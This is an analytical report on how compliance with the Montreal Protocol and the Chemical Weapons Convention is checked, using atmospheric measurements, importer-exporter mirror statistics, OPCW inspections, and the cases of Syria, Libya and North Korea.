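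The regional estimates total about 6,100 tonnes, which leaves about 8,100 tonnes with no known location. The science panel has had no estimates since 2019 for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States. But these five countries reported generating only about 1,700 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, about 7 per cent of the world total. Even if their plants had released all of it, most of the missing gas would still have come from elsewhere. It could come from parts of China that measurements at Gosan do not cover, from plants that generate more than their owners report, or from an unidentified source.

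Reported emissions differ in ways that the technical experts could not fully explain. India reported zero emissions from its five plants in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Mexico reported 128.5 tonnes from one plant in 2021 and 400 grams in 2024. China's 23 plants reported an average of about 41 tonnes each in 2024. Plants differ in size, design and the quality of their incinerators, and Mexico's figures may simply reflect a new incinerator. But countries have not described their methods in enough detail for anyone to tell whether they measured the same things.

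### How an honest report can miss the gas

A plant can report zero HFC-23 emissions in good faith while still releasing the gas. For example, it might test its main vent four times a year, each time when the gas happens to be going to the incinerator. The operator would then report zero even if gas escaped through that vent on other days or from an untested storage tank. Another operator might enter zero whenever the concentration is too low for the instrument to detect. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel gives examples of this kind and notes that only inspections of individual plants could confirm them.

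A figure that omits leaks from equipment and vents is incorrect, because the treaty's rules count them as emissions, but reporting it is different from reporting a figure the operator knows to be false. In December 2025, China issued a national standard for calculating and reporting these emissions, effective March 2026. The standard should make future reports easier to compare, but it cannot correct those for 2023.

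In other cases, the report is accurate but the gas comes from sources that the form does not cover. Article 7 reports cover HFC-23 only from plants that make HCFCs or HFCs. South Korea reported zero for 2023, while scientists inferred emissions of 230 tonnes from atmospheric measurements. In its report to the climate treaty for 2022, however, South Korea listed emissions of about 184 tonnes from refrigeration, fire protection and electronics. Most of the gap may therefore come from sources outside the ozone treaty's form.

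A similar explanation cannot account for the excess in eastern China, which is larger than the technical experts' highest estimate for all known sources in the world. Either plants there released far more than they reported, or the region has a large source that experts have missed. In the first case, China's Article 7 figures are wrong, either intentionally or because of poor measurement. In the second, they might be accurate for everything the form covers.

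### Carbon tetrachloride and leaking feedstock

Carbon tetrachloride was once a common solvent and dry-cleaning fluid. The treaty now bans most uses that release it, but chemical firms still make large amounts as feedstock. For years, atmospheric measurements implied much higher emissions than countries' reports could explain. *SPARC Report on the Mystery of Carbon Tetrachloride* (2016), edited by Liang, Newman and Reimann, accounted for part of the gap by adding sources that the reports left out, such as emissions from plants that make related chemicals.

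More recent work points to the same kind of omission. Researchers led by the Swiss institute Empa compared air measurements with the production that countries had reported. According to *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026), an average of 3 to 4 per cent of feedstock chemicals escape, several times the share experts had originally assumed.

This can happen even if no country has misreported anything. The treaty's formula for consumption subtracts feedstock, so a feedstock leak does not change a country's official consumption or push it over its limit. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, applying a loss rate of 3.6 per cent, estimates that HCFC-22 used as feedstock caused about 35,000 tonnes of emissions in 2024.

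Feedstock leaks also make cheating harder to detect, because both illegal CFC-11 production and a leaky but legal factory can raise carbon tetrachloride levels downwind. Researchers need further evidence to tell the two apart, such as CFC-11 and CFC-12 rising at around the same time.

### Gaps and delays in the monitoring network

Atmospheric measurements are best at detecting large violations that last for years. Their margin of error for global HFC-23 emissions is 700 tonnes a year, so the global total could not reveal a plant that secretly released 300 tonnes. They cannot detect breaches as small as Israel's in 2024, which was less than 3 ODP tonnes. They also do not measure production directly, and a banned gas sealed into new equipment may leave little trace in the air for years.

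Atmospheric results also arrive late, because scientists need several years of readings to separate a real change from natural variation. CFC-11 emissions started rising after 2012, but the first paper on the rise appeared in 2018, and the paper locating much of it appeared in 2019. The gap between reported and measured HFC-23 emissions opened more than a decade ago, and its cause is still unknown.

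New stations would help most in places that no station now covers. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed setting them up in under-represented regions, particularly in the global South. They also discussed money, data-sharing and liability. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree on the arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision. A host government might reasonably worry that its station would produce evidence against it or a neighbour.

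IISD reported that the HFC-23 gap had already been one of the more contentious subjects at the previous year's meeting. In 2026 the members adopted a decision on it, encouraging countries to share emissions estimates based on air measurements, along with any analysis of how much HFC-23 their plants generate and emit. They also asked the science panel for more work. Sharing is voluntary, so a country can withhold measurements that contradict its own reports.

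## Importers' and exporters' records compared

When a controlled chemical crosses a border, the exporting and importing governments should both record it. These paired records are called mirror statistics. They are usually available sooner than air measurements, they name both countries, and they cover chemicals that hardly escape into the air. But they come from the same firms and governments whose reports are in doubt, so both figures can be wrong even when they agree.

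### An example

Suppose state A declares that it exported 500 tonnes of a refrigerant to state B last year, while B declares that it imported 320 tonnes from A. An analyst with access to the shipping papers might explain most of the 180-tonne gap as follows.

| What happened | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| 60 tonnes left A in December and arrived in January, while B's total includes 25 tonnes that A shipped the December before | 35 |
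| Cargo passed through B's port on its way to state C | 80 |
| A counted the whole weight of a mixture, and B counted only the controlled ingredient | 45 |
| Unexplained | 20 |

The last 20 tonnes might be small consignments below B's reporting threshold, or they might have been smuggled. A clerk might also have entered the wrong customs code, since gas names such as R134, R134a and R143a are easy to confuse. The analyst can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the gap, and couldn't have explained the other 160 tonnes without the shipping papers.

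Economists were comparing trade records in this way by the 1960s. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei used such comparisons to test for tax evasion. For each product, they compared Hong Kong's reported exports to mainland China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong. The gap was larger for products that China taxed more heavily, and each extra percentage point of tax went with about 3 per cent more evasion. Late ships and clerical errors also create gaps, but there is no obvious reason for them to be more common among highly taxed goods. Gaps also tended to be larger when a closely related product carried a lower tax, which suggests that some importers declared their goods as the lower-taxed product.

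For refrigerants, the main incentive to cheat is usually a limit on imports. If smuggling causes a gap between importers' and exporters' records, the gap should widen when the limit tightens and prices rise. Imports might also surge in neighbouring countries with weaker controls, or under the customs code of a similar, unrestricted product.

### Import and export licences

Article 4B of the Montreal Protocol, added by a 1997 amendment, requires members to license imports and exports of controlled substances, including used and recycled gas. The treaty does not require quotas, which limit how much a firm or country may trade in a year, but most members use them, and developing countries must have them to receive money from the Multilateral Fund. In a well-run system, officials check each application against the firm's remaining quota, and customs officers check the cargo against the licence.

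Many licensing systems are weaker than this. *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), summarises an Ozone Secretariat review of 100 of them. Only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, 29 issued a separate licence for each shipment, and 25 had fully electronic licensing integrated with customs clearance. About a quarter covered goods in transit.

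Officials can also compare the two sides' information before the gas leaves port. Under a scheme called informal prior informed consent, launched in 2006, countries share information on planned trade, so an exporting country can check whether the buyer may import the gas. EIA's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) reports that 112 countries and the EU use the scheme. They made 5,834 queries in 2023–24, covering about 250,000 tonnes of controlled substances. By one estimate, the scheme has prevented at least 7,000 tonnes of illegal trade in ten years. But it is voluntary, and most trade takes place outside it. Suggestions at a 2025 workshop to make it a formal part of the treaty met strong resistance.

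Comparing records afterwards is harder because, according to EIA, each year since 2019 79 to 87 members have not named the source of their imports.

Smuggling also makes the treaty's total for world consumption too low. If a country records an export of 100 tonnes that the buyer's country never records, the exporting country's calculated consumption falls by 100 tonnes and no other country's rises.

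### Chinese exports and European imports

The largest dispute over mirror statistics for refrigerants concerns HFCs shipped from China to the European Union. The EU began limiting HFCs in 2015, before the Kigali Amendment took effect, and it sets its quotas in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). One kilogram of R404A, a common supermarket refrigerant, warms the climate as much as 3.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In mid-2025, quota cost about €16 per tonne of CO2e on average, so buying enough for one kilogram of R404A added about €62 to its price, a cost that smugglers avoid.

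EFCTC, a trade group of European refrigerant makers, produced the highest of the early estimates. Its consultants at Oxera compared Chinese records of HFC exports to the EU with the EU's records of imports from China. For 2018 the Chinese total was 27 per cent higher, a gap of 19 million tonnes of CO2e. EFCTC (2020) added 15 million tonnes because Chinese exports to the EU's neighbours had risen by more than it thought normal market growth could explain. The result was 34 million tonnes, or a third of the EU's legal quota, as the trade news site Cooling Post reported in *Illegal imports a third of the European F-gas quota*. Oxera was more careful, saying that illegal trade "could be one of the reasons" for the differences.

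Only the 19 million tonnes came from mirror statistics. For the other 15 million, EFCTC had to assume that gas sent to countries such as Ukraine was more than they needed and would end up in the EU.

The European Commission had already examined Chinese export data that industry had bought and passed on. Its *Indications of illegal HFC trade based on an analysis of data* (2019) found a large gap for 2018, none for 2017 and another large one for 2016. Smuggling would not be expected to produce this pattern. In 2016 the EU's limit was still 91 per cent of the baseline and prices had hardly risen, and the incentive to smuggle was at least as strong in 2017.

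The Commission doubted the Chinese data, partly because it did not know how they had been compiled. Exporters also might not know a cargo's final destination. Landlocked Austria, for example, hardly appeared in the Chinese records, perhaps because exporters had entered the port where the gas would be unloaded. If they did the same with gas passing through Rotterdam to a country outside the EU, they would inflate the EU total. Allowing for zero, one or two months at sea made little difference, so shipping times did not explain the discrepancy.

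The growth in exports to neighbouring countries may also have had innocent explanations. Chinese exports to Turkey and Russia had grown by about 10 per cent a year, which the Commission thought domestic use could plausibly explain. Some importers may have been stocking up before the Kigali Amendment took effect. Ukraine's imports had grown fast enough to worry the Commission, but the Commission decided that it could not estimate the amount of illegal trade.

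Its argument about 2016 is good evidence that the Chinese data contained large errors, but it does not rule out smuggling in 2018. Smuggling may also have started before prices rose. EIA's *Doors Wide Open* cites a claim by Honeywell, a major HFC producer, that HFCs equivalent to 10 million tonnes of CO2 entered illegally in 2015.

Cooling Post reported that EFCTC later recalculated its 2018 estimate because of what it called a "data integrity issue", and put illegal imports for 2018 and 2019 together at up to 73 million tonnes. Up to 31 million of that was for 2019, which leaves 42 million for 2018, almost a quarter more than the first estimate. A revision this large supports the Commission's doubts about the data.

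The EIA added up estimated production and imports, subtracted exports, and concluded that firms had sold 16 per cent more HFCs in 2018 than their quotas allowed. Once companies had filed their 2018 reports, the Commission repeated the calculation with the reported figures. The total fell from 117.4 to 100.2 million tonnes, and the excess disappeared. The biggest difference was in EU production, which the EIA had put at 49.6 million tonnes and companies reported as 35.3 million. The recalculation undermines the EIA's estimate, but it relies on companies' own reports, so it could not reveal gas they had left out.

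The Commission also compared companies' reports with EU customs statistics. Companies reported importing 111 million tonnes of HFCs in 2018, and the customs statistics showed 109 million. Importers who declared their HFCs at customs therefore seem to have reported them under the quota system as well. But this comparison, too, misses gas hidden from customs, which would be absent from both totals. The Commission concluded that most illegal trade was probably hidden in this way.

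Every party to this dispute has a stake in the outcome. Refrigerant makers lose sales to smugglers, and in 2022 the industry estimated that illegal gas might make up as much as 30 per cent of the European market and cost the industry up to €640 million a year in profits. The Commission was judging a quota system that it runs. The trade records are consistent with smuggling on the scale the industry describes, but they are too unreliable to establish it.

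### Seizures, market surveys and undercover purchases

Seizures prove that smuggling happens. The EIA's database shows that European authorities seized about 250 tonnes of HFCs in 2023 and 670 tonnes in 2024, with Italy reporting the most. The EIA acknowledges that the increase may reflect more smuggling, more searching or both. In Operation Demeter, a yearly campaign, customs services around the world seized about 345 tonnes of HFCs and ozone-depleting substances in 2024 and 168 tonnes in 2025, but this drop doesn't show that smuggling halved.

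Seizures are small compared with the estimates from trade data. The 670 tonnes seized in 2024 would equal about 2.6 million tonnes of CO2e if they were all R404A, or just under 1 million if they were all R134a, a weaker greenhouse gas. The EU's yearly quota is now about 43 million tonnes of CO2e and will fall to about 22 million in 2027, which will probably push prices up again. No one knows how much gas gets through for every tonne seized.

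Seizures have continued in 2026. Greek officers confiscated 1,296 cylinders at crossings from Turkey and North Macedonia, and the unpaid duties on them exceeded €338,000, according to Katsaros (2026), in *ΑΑΔΕ*.

Field investigations reveal methods of evasion that trade statistics cannot. In Italy in 2025, a refrigerant importer's representative told undercover EIA investigators that the business had quota for about 3,200 cylinders a year but sold 6,000 to 7,000, and that it invoiced R404A as another gas. The company rejected the EIA's findings. A junior employee at a second firm offered a similar false invoice, but a senior colleague withdrew the offer.

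The EIA also collected 50 advertisements from Facebook Marketplace in Poland. Sellers asked an average of €21 per kilogram for R404A in refillable cylinders. Service companies normally paid €80, and buying the quota alone cost €62. A seller who had received quota directly from the EU might be able to charge less than one who had bought it, so a low price is grounds for suspicion but not proof.

Journalismfund Europe's *The Online Market for Super-Pollutant Gases*, published in November 2026, describes a similar trade on Alibaba and other sites. Sellers were willing to ship HFCs to Europe without asking for the necessary documents. The journalists traced gas made in China through Bulgaria, Serbia and Romania to larger markets such as Italy.

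Older refrigerants are also traded illegally. *Cold play* (Ngwenya, 2026) recounts how a reporter in Durban paid cash to an unregistered dealer for a cylinder of R22, the trade name for HCFC-22. This purchase shows that the gas is on sale, but not how common such sales are.

A market survey comes closer to measuring illegal use. In 2019 the government of the German state of Hessen surveyed car repair shops and concluded that about 25 per cent of the HFC R134a used there was illegal. But 68 per cent of respondents did not know whether quota covered the gas they bought, so the estimate must be rough. It also covers only one gas in one region. In 2021 Germany began requiring sellers throughout the supply chain to document that their HFCs were covered by quota, whereas the EU as a whole requires proof only when gas first enters its market.

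Governments could add to this evidence by reporting their own cases. The Montreal Protocol's members have repeatedly invited one another to do so, but reporting is voluntary, and the Ozone Secretariat considers the number of reported cases low given the likely size of the trade.

### Transfer discrepancies under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The OPCW can compare importers' and exporters' records more systematically, because members must name the partner country when they declare imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Its secretariat records a transfer discrepancy when the two declarations differ by more than the threshold for that chemical (30 tonnes for Schedule 3). One state may have declared a trade that the other left out, or both may have declared it but in different quantities.

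The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), and the 2023 figures come from the OPCW (2025).

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers declared | 1,603 | 1,613 |
| Transfers above the threshold | 817 | 807 |
| Of these, transfers that did not match | 581 (71%) | 567 (70%) |
| States involved in mismatches | 92 | 89 |

The 70 per cent failure rate is less serious than it sounds because it counts cases rather than tonnes. A difference of 31 tonnes in a trade of 10,000 tonnes counts as much as a trade that one side never declared. Members traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023, and the number of discrepancies does not show how much of that was in dispute.

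The mismatch rate also overstates how often each state makes a mistake, because one wrong declaration is enough to produce one. Suppose each side gets its figure right 55 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Both would then be right in about 30 per cent of cases (0.55 × 0.55), the share that matched in 2023. More than half of the declarations could therefore have been correct.

OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes of mismatches between importers' and exporters' records. Officials enter quantities in litres instead of kilograms, or in kilograms instead of tonnes. Some countries read "1,500 tonnes" as fifteen hundred tonnes and others as one and a half. Officials also enter the wrong chemical, or count the full weight of a mixture when only part of it is a listed chemical.

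In other cases, neither state has made an error. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can create a discrepancy in both years. Different national rules can also cause discrepancies. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting country counts mixtures containing more than 10 per cent of a chemical, while the importer uses the treaty's limit of 30 per cent. As a result, the exporter declares 25.8 tonnes and the importer declares 21.

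A country can also apply the right threshold to each firm instead of to the national total. Suppose several firms together export 2.6 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, but the law requires reports only from firms that export at least one tonne. One firm reports 1.2 tonnes. The others each export less than a tonne and report nothing, so the government declares 1.2 tonnes, while the importing country declares 2.6.

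Britain avoids this problem by having no minimum threshold for reports on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. In 2025, 253 organisations supplied data on activities below the treaty's thresholds, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Only nine filed the fuller declarations for Schedule 2 chemicals, and none did for Schedule 3. But Britain's figures can still differ from those of trading partners that collect less data.

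Transit causes further confusion. An exporter may list as the destination a country where the cargo only changed ships, and a government may not know what has entered a free port on its territory.

### Why the discrepancy rate has barely moved

The OPCW has not published a full explanation for the steady rate of mismatches, but its list of causes suggests that some will recur even if officials make no mistakes. Correcting last year's declarations does not prevent new mismatches when goods leave in December and arrive in January, when a country's law requires data only from large traders, or when members keep stricter concentration limits than the treaty requires, as the treaty allows.

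Resolving a discrepancy also takes effort from both states. When the secretariat asks about one, a state may reply that it has checked its data and found no error. If its trading partner does the same, the discrepancy remains. Confidentiality also slows the work, because officials are not allowed to name the other country in an ordinary email about the case.

Training has so far reached only some of the states involved. In October 2024 the secretariat held a workshop on the subject in Madrid for 28 people from 16 countries, according to the OPCW's *Update on Events Organised by the Technical Secretariat* (2025). The workshop came too late to affect the declarations for 2023.

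Importers' and exporters' records can agree much better when there are few transfers. For 2023, members declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, and both the exporting and importing states had notified and declared 28 of them. States must notify the OPCW of each of these transfers in advance, so officials deal with a single shipment instead of reconstructing a year's trade from many firms' records. Requiring the same for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals would mean sending notices for a far larger commercial trade. The informal consent scheme for ozone-depleting substances and HFCs shows that governments can check many shipments beforehand, but it doesn't show that all of them would agree to do so.

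A state that secretly kept 50 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical would be hard to pick out among more than 500 mismatches, most of which may well be harmless. Inspectors could still look for unusual patterns, such as one country's declared imports of a precursor always being far below its partners' declared exports to it.

### Smuggling that leaves no mismatch

Mirror statistics work only if the two records are at least partly independent. If customs officers in both countries copy the quantity and product name from the same invoice without opening the cylinders, a false invoice will produce two false records that match. In Poland, laboratory tests by the environmental group Prozon found that gas sold as R449A was really R404A, which has almost three times the warming effect. If the gas had been mislabelled at the factory, trade records would not have revealed it.

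The comparison also fails when neither side records the trade, or when only one side has to. For 2023, seven members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three countries outside the treaty. Those countries send the OPCW no declarations to compare. Comparisons of bulk gas can miss refrigerant inside finished equipment. EIA's *Illegal refrigerant gases imported into the EU inside products* describes illegal HFCs that Dutch customs officers found in products. Trade data on AI chips could have a similar gap if the chips cross borders inside servers.

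Production for the home market leaves no trade record. If foam makers in Shandong bought their illegal CFC-11 from Chinese workshops, China's trade figures could still have matched every other country's exactly.

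## Inspections of chemical weapons declarations

Inspectors can open a storage tank or count the shells in a bunker, a direct check that air samples and customs records don't allow. Every year, OPCW teams make routine visits to industrial plants that states have declared, to check that the work there is peaceful and matches the declaration. The OPCW also investigates the weapons declarations of the few states that have admitted to owning chemical weapons, and one of these investigations has lasted more than a decade. The most serious omissions found so far were in weapons declarations.

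### How the OPCW chooses plants

By the end of 2024, 80 states had declared 5,502 industrial facilities, and inspectors had the right to visit 5,072 of them. Most of the others handle too little. For example, routine inspections cover a Schedule 3 site only if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year, well above the threshold for declaring it. The OPCW's annual report for 2024 gives these figures:

| Group | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share | Inspector-days per visit |
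|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |
| **Total** | **5,072** | **200** | **4%** | **11** |

The OPCW inspects Schedule 1 and 2 facilities more often than other sites, at a frequency based partly on its assessment of each facility's risk. It selects sites that make Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals at random, with weights that spread the inspections among countries. If a site makes both, an inspection under one category also counts under the other, so the site should be selected less often.

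The convention also caps the number of these random visits a country can receive in a year at 3 plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in the two groups, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 1,000 such sites would get at most 20 visits a year, or an average of one per site every 50 years.

At the 2024 rate, inspectors would need 32 years to visit every plant that makes unlisted chemicals. Before the covid pandemic, they carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 80 in 2021 and has since risen to 200.

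### What inspectors compare

Plants in the two lower-risk groups get five days' notice of an inspection, and Schedule 2 plants get at least two. Managers brief the inspectors and show them around the plant. The inspectors then compare the declaration with the equipment, the stocks and any company records they can access.

Suppose a plant has declared that it turned 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, into ink. Its books show 5 tonnes in stock at the start of the year, 42 tonnes bought and 7 tonnes left at the end. So:

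amount used = 5 + 42 − 7 = 40 tonnes

This agrees with the declaration, but the plant might have used the chemical for something other than ink. If each tonne of ink needs 0.2 tonnes of thiodiglycol, 40 tonnes of the chemical should have made 200 tonnes of ink. If the plant can account for only 150 tonnes of ink, which would have needed 30 tonnes of thiodiglycol, the inspectors will want to know where the other 10 tonnes went.

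At plants making unlisted chemicals, inspectors check only that the site broadly matches its declaration and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. They look for equipment that the declared product would not need, such as unusually corrosion-resistant reactors, and can take samples. The visit normally lasts no more than a day.

### Results for 2024

None of the 200 inspections in 2024 led to a recorded "uncertainty", the OPCW's term for a serious unresolved doubt about a plant. Eleven left issues that needed further attention. After 108 inspections (54 per cent), the inspectors recommended that the state provide more information in its declarations. Three other visits to plants in the unlisted group were unnecessary, because only errors in their declarations had made the plants open to inspection.

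The 108 recommendations suggest that many declarations lack detail, but the OPCW does not say how many recommendations concerned quantities and how many concerned minor details. The three mistaken visits were about 2 per cent of the inspections in that group. If that rate is typical, about 100 of the 4,441 plants on the inspection list should not be there, though with only three cases the true number could easily be as low as 20 or as high as 280.

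Even for declared plants, the absence of uncertainties is limited evidence of compliance. Suppose that 1 per cent of the plants making unlisted chemicals, or about 44, had a serious problem that any inspector would recognise. The chance that 137 randomly chosen visits would miss all of them is about 25 per cent (0.99^137). Several years of similar results would make a problem that widespread unlikely, but a handful of plants could still have serious problems.

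### Plants that no state has declared

The OPCW draws its random sample from the list of declared plants, so it cannot select an undeclared plant. Even if it inspected every plant on the list each year and found nothing wrong, it would still know almost nothing about plants missing from the list. The 113 members that have declared no industrial facilities receive no routine industry inspections, so inspectors cannot confirm that these countries have nothing to declare.

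Routine inspections can still make cheating harder. A government that wanted to make a nerve agent would take a risk by using a declared plant, where inspectors might arrive with five days' notice. It would do better to build a secret plant, but that would cost more, and the plant's staff and supplies might attract attention. Routine inspections would not find the secret plant, though if the government imported a precursor, a transfer discrepancy might suggest that the plant existed.

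### Weapons declarations

Eight states have declared chemical weapons to the OPCW: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that has asked the OPCW not to name it. Inspectors checked the declared stocks against the inventories and watched their destruction. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of all 70,494 tonnes declared in Category 1, which covers weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals. The 100 per cent destruction rate counts only declared weapons, so it would be the same if a state had left some off its list.

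Syria's declaration was the most disputed. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention the next month and then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships took the declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them.

The OPCW's secretariat soon doubted that Syria's declaration was complete. In 2014 it set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which compared Syria's statements with samples, documents and interviews. Whenever the team found a serious gap or contradiction, the secretariat raised it with Syria's national authority as an "outstanding issue". By the end of 2024 the secretariat had raised 26 such issues and considered 7 resolved.

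Syria amended its declaration 20 times in response to the team's work, adding a production plant, four research facilities, activities involving six more warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions. An honest government is very unlikely to have forgotten four research facilities and work on six agents, even during a civil war, though it might have overlooked a few shells.

Some questions remained unanswered for years. In November 2018, at a research centre in Barzah, Damascus, inspectors detected a chemical from a Schedule 2 family related to nerve agents. They were still asking about it in November 2024, when Syrian officials gave them no new technical information.

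There was also evidence that Syria still had sarin. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, three years after the declared chemicals left the country. Syria must have either kept undeclared stocks or started production again, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had made and stored those used in the attacks. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 OPCW members suspended its voting rights.

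### Syria after the change of government

President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December 2024. OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025, now with the help of the Syrian authorities.

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the 152nd in a monthly series, states that by 23 May 2026 the secretariat had information on more than 100 locations that might have played a part in the programme, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. Its teams had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples. They had concluded that Syria might need to declare at least four of the locations visited.

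At one site, samples from decaying buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. A second set, taken in January 2026, contained another agent. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared gas cylinders disappeared from a location that Syria had reported to the secretariat, and the new army opened an investigation.

Security threats forced the teams to leave Syria in March 2026. After returning, they visited several undeclared sites in the north of the coastal region and in central Syria in early May. There they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

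In June, Syria amended its declaration again to add another production plant, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. The American representative told the meeting that the bombs and rockets resembled those used in the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun and the 2013 attack on Ghouta. The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. In early November, an OPCW team identified what it believes is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency.

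Russia, an ally of the Assad government, told the Council in September that the OPCW had dragged the case out for more than ten years for political reasons. The discoveries are strong evidence against this, because inspectors had suspected for years that the declaration left out munitions and facilities, and it did leave out some. But the bombs were empty, so finding them doesn't settle the larger question of how much sarin and other agent Assad's government kept.

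Syria's new declarations are self-reports too. The present government has good reason to look for weapons, since it can blame its predecessor for them and has regained its rights by cooperating. But the missing cylinders show that it does not fully control the sites.

### Libya's undeclared shells

Libya joined the convention in 2004, when Muammar Gaddafi gave up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas in bulk and more than 3,500 empty bombs. OPCW inspectors checked these stocks and later monitored the destruction of the mustard gas. The destruction was still under way when the uprising against Gaddafi began in 2011.

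In November 2011, Libya's new government told the OPCW that it had found more chemical weapons. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed several hundred munitions filled with mustard gas, mostly artillery shells. The munitions held well under a tenth as much agent as Libya had declared. But Libya had declared no filled munitions, so Gaddafi's government had left out the weapons that were ready to fire.

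A state can also submit an incomplete declaration in good faith. Albania joined the convention in the 1990s. In 2002 it found about 16 tonnes of forgotten chemical agent, mostly mustard gas, in a bunker, and it declared the stock the following year.

At least three of the eight states that declared weapons had more than they first reported. In Libya and Syria, a new government opened the old one's depots and archives. Few other declarations have been tested this way, so these cases don't show what share of all such declarations are incomplete.

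### North Korea's plutonium

In North Korea, inspectors found a contradiction within months and without a change of government. In May 1992 the country gave its first declaration of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. North Korea reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

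IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon nuclear complex with cloths and had laboratories analyse the dust. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separating plutonium chemically removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. For every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 after one year, 10 after two years and 16 after three. Scientists can therefore calculate from this ratio when the plutonium was last separated.

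The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If it had done so only once, they should all have given the same date. The waste that North Korea showed the inspectors also did not match its declared plutonium.

Inspectors could detect an omission by taking samples at a declared site because the undeclared work had been done there and left lasting traces. The samples could not have revealed a plant elsewhere. They also could not show how much plutonium was missing, since a speck of dust can come from a few grams or several kilograms. American intelligence thought that North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs.

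The IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites that might contain nuclear waste, which could have helped it estimate the amount. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to accept inspections.

### Working out what is missing

One shell or sample that a declaration cannot explain is enough to show that the declaration is incomplete. To work out what is missing, inspectors must reconstruct the history of the whole programme:

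amount missing = amount made − amount declared − amount used − amount destroyed before the declaration

Suppose purchase records suggest that a state made 90 to 110 tonnes of an agent. It declares a stockpile of 60 tonnes and says its army fired 20 tonnes in a war and burned another 15 in the desert. If inspectors can confirm both claims, no more than 15 tonnes is missing, and perhaps none. If they can confirm neither, as much as 50 tonnes may be missing.

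In December 2024, the OPCW's director-general said that Syria might never have declared some of its chemical weapons, and that the secretariat had no way to verify what had happened to others that Syria had declared (OPCW, 2024). These declared weapons may no longer exist.

In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed weapons that it had not declared to UN inspectors, and it kept poor records. The inspectors could never fully account for the old arsenal, including about 550 shells filled with mustard gas. The American and British governments cited such gaps in their case for invading Iraq in 2003. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards found only scattered old munitions, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. Iraq's early declarations had been false, but the invading governments were wrong to infer that the missing weapons still existed.

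The report for May 2026 still lists 19 of the 26 outstanding issues in Syria as unresolved, despite that month's discoveries. To close them, the secretariat needs to know what the programme made and what happened to it, and it relies heavily on documents and witnesses to find out. Syria had given it about 100,000 documents by October (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). OPCW staff have also interviewed former chemical weapons experts. Syria's authorities have detained 18 suspects, including senior technical officials (Reuters, 2026, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*), and their testimony might fill some of the gaps.

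### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

Any member of the convention can ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection at any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW still trains its inspectors for one.

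The accuser would have to name a location, and its evidence would often come from spies or satellites whose abilities it wants to keep secret. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, but it can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. In those five days it might move or destroy what it was hiding. If the inspectors then found nothing, the accuser could be embarrassed, and the accused government would say that the inspectors had cleared it.

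Governments may also fear that requesting an inspection will prompt a request in return, aimed at their own military or commercial secrets. The treaty lets a state protect these during an inspection, for example by covering equipment or limiting which rooms the team enters. These protections did not satisfy the US Congress, which passed a law in 1998 that allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The treaty contains no such exception.

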